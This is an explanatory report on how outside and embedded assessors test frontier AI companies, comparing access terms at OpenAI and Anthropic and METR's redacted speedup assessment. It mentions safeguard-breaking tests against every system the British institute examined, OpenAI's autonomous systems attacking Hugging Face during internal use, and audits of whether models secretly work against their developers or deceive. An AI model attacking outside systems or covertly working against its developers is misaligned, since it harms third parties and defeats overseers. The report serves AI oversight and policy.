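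The British institute publishes research, free testing software called Inspect, and reports on trends across models. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had tested, but also that there had been real progress. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert work, while breaking those of another model released six months later took more than seven hours. The extra time matters because it stops people with less patience or skill. A committee that had heard only that testers broke every system might have concluded that the companies' safeguards were worthless.

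Tests like these need people whom AI companies also want to hire. The British government exempted the institute from its usual pay limits, and advertisements in 2025 offered the most senior researchers £145,000 a year, about half of it a special allowance for technical talent. That is high for a civil servant but far below what a leading AI company can pay. The institute has still attracted people from the companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits know where a company's tests are likely to be weak, but they may also have friends there, and some will go back.

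The main limit on both institutes is that a company can stop cooperating. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to keep harsh findings quiet, even if they never act on it. The American centre no longer publishes its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding such findings.

### Assessors inside the companies

Tests of a finished model miss much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause lay so early in development that tests on the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research wants outside assessors to have the same access as employees.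 It is a testing company that has been working to become such an assessor, so it gains if others accept the argument, but the incident it cites is still a strong example.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised access of this kind. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff got company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; Anthropic's other evaluators get less access.

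OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with its own task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices, with no fixed end | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto | Sensitive material in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what falls into them |
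| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are, over six weeks | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |
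| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |

Reinforcement learning, in the third row, is training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that one training run. The main readers of Goodfire's work, by contrast, are OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a legislator shouldn't count it as an outside check.

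The OpenAI arrangements fall short of what Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which may discourage employees who know about a problem from speaking up.

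OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. A company also has ordinary reasons for caution, such as protecting trade secrets and its staff's private conversations. None of this explains why Altman promised more two months earlier.

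Some of the terms are less restrictive than they first appear. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits in public as essential to the pilot. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

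Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Security researchers have long worked this way, because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the same delay could keep a problem hidden until after a release, so it should have a fixed limit.

### What the first assessment showed about access

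METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of what access can achieve. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

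Access revealed something that no outsider could have found. Anthropic announced in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the private version that the speedup was below twofold.

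Readers of such a report have to take much of it on trust, so the assessor's independence matters more. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would usually have to step aside. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

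The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but the criticism of its independence is weaker than it looks. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including its review of the February risk report. Friendship may still affect which questions its staff think to ask, and a published report would not show this. Assessors without such ties would be hard to find while most people who understand these systems have worked, studied or lived alongside the people who build them.

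As a partial remedy, Cotra proposes that assessors publish as much of their evidence and method as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the assessors too, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a lenient one. Redactions weaken this protection, because when Anthropic removes the most informative evidence, readers lose the means of checking METR as well as Anthropic.

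A government could ease the conflict between access and independence in ways that the companies can't. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But those examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Congress could give assessors of AI companies a similar right to stay. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't provide for giving a copy to any public body. Congress could also have a government tester with the right security clearance compare the full version with the public one and tell legislators whether the redactions had changed the meaning, without revealing trade secrets.

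Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. It will at least be easy to judge the proposal on whether a company could still end an assessor's access after a bad report.
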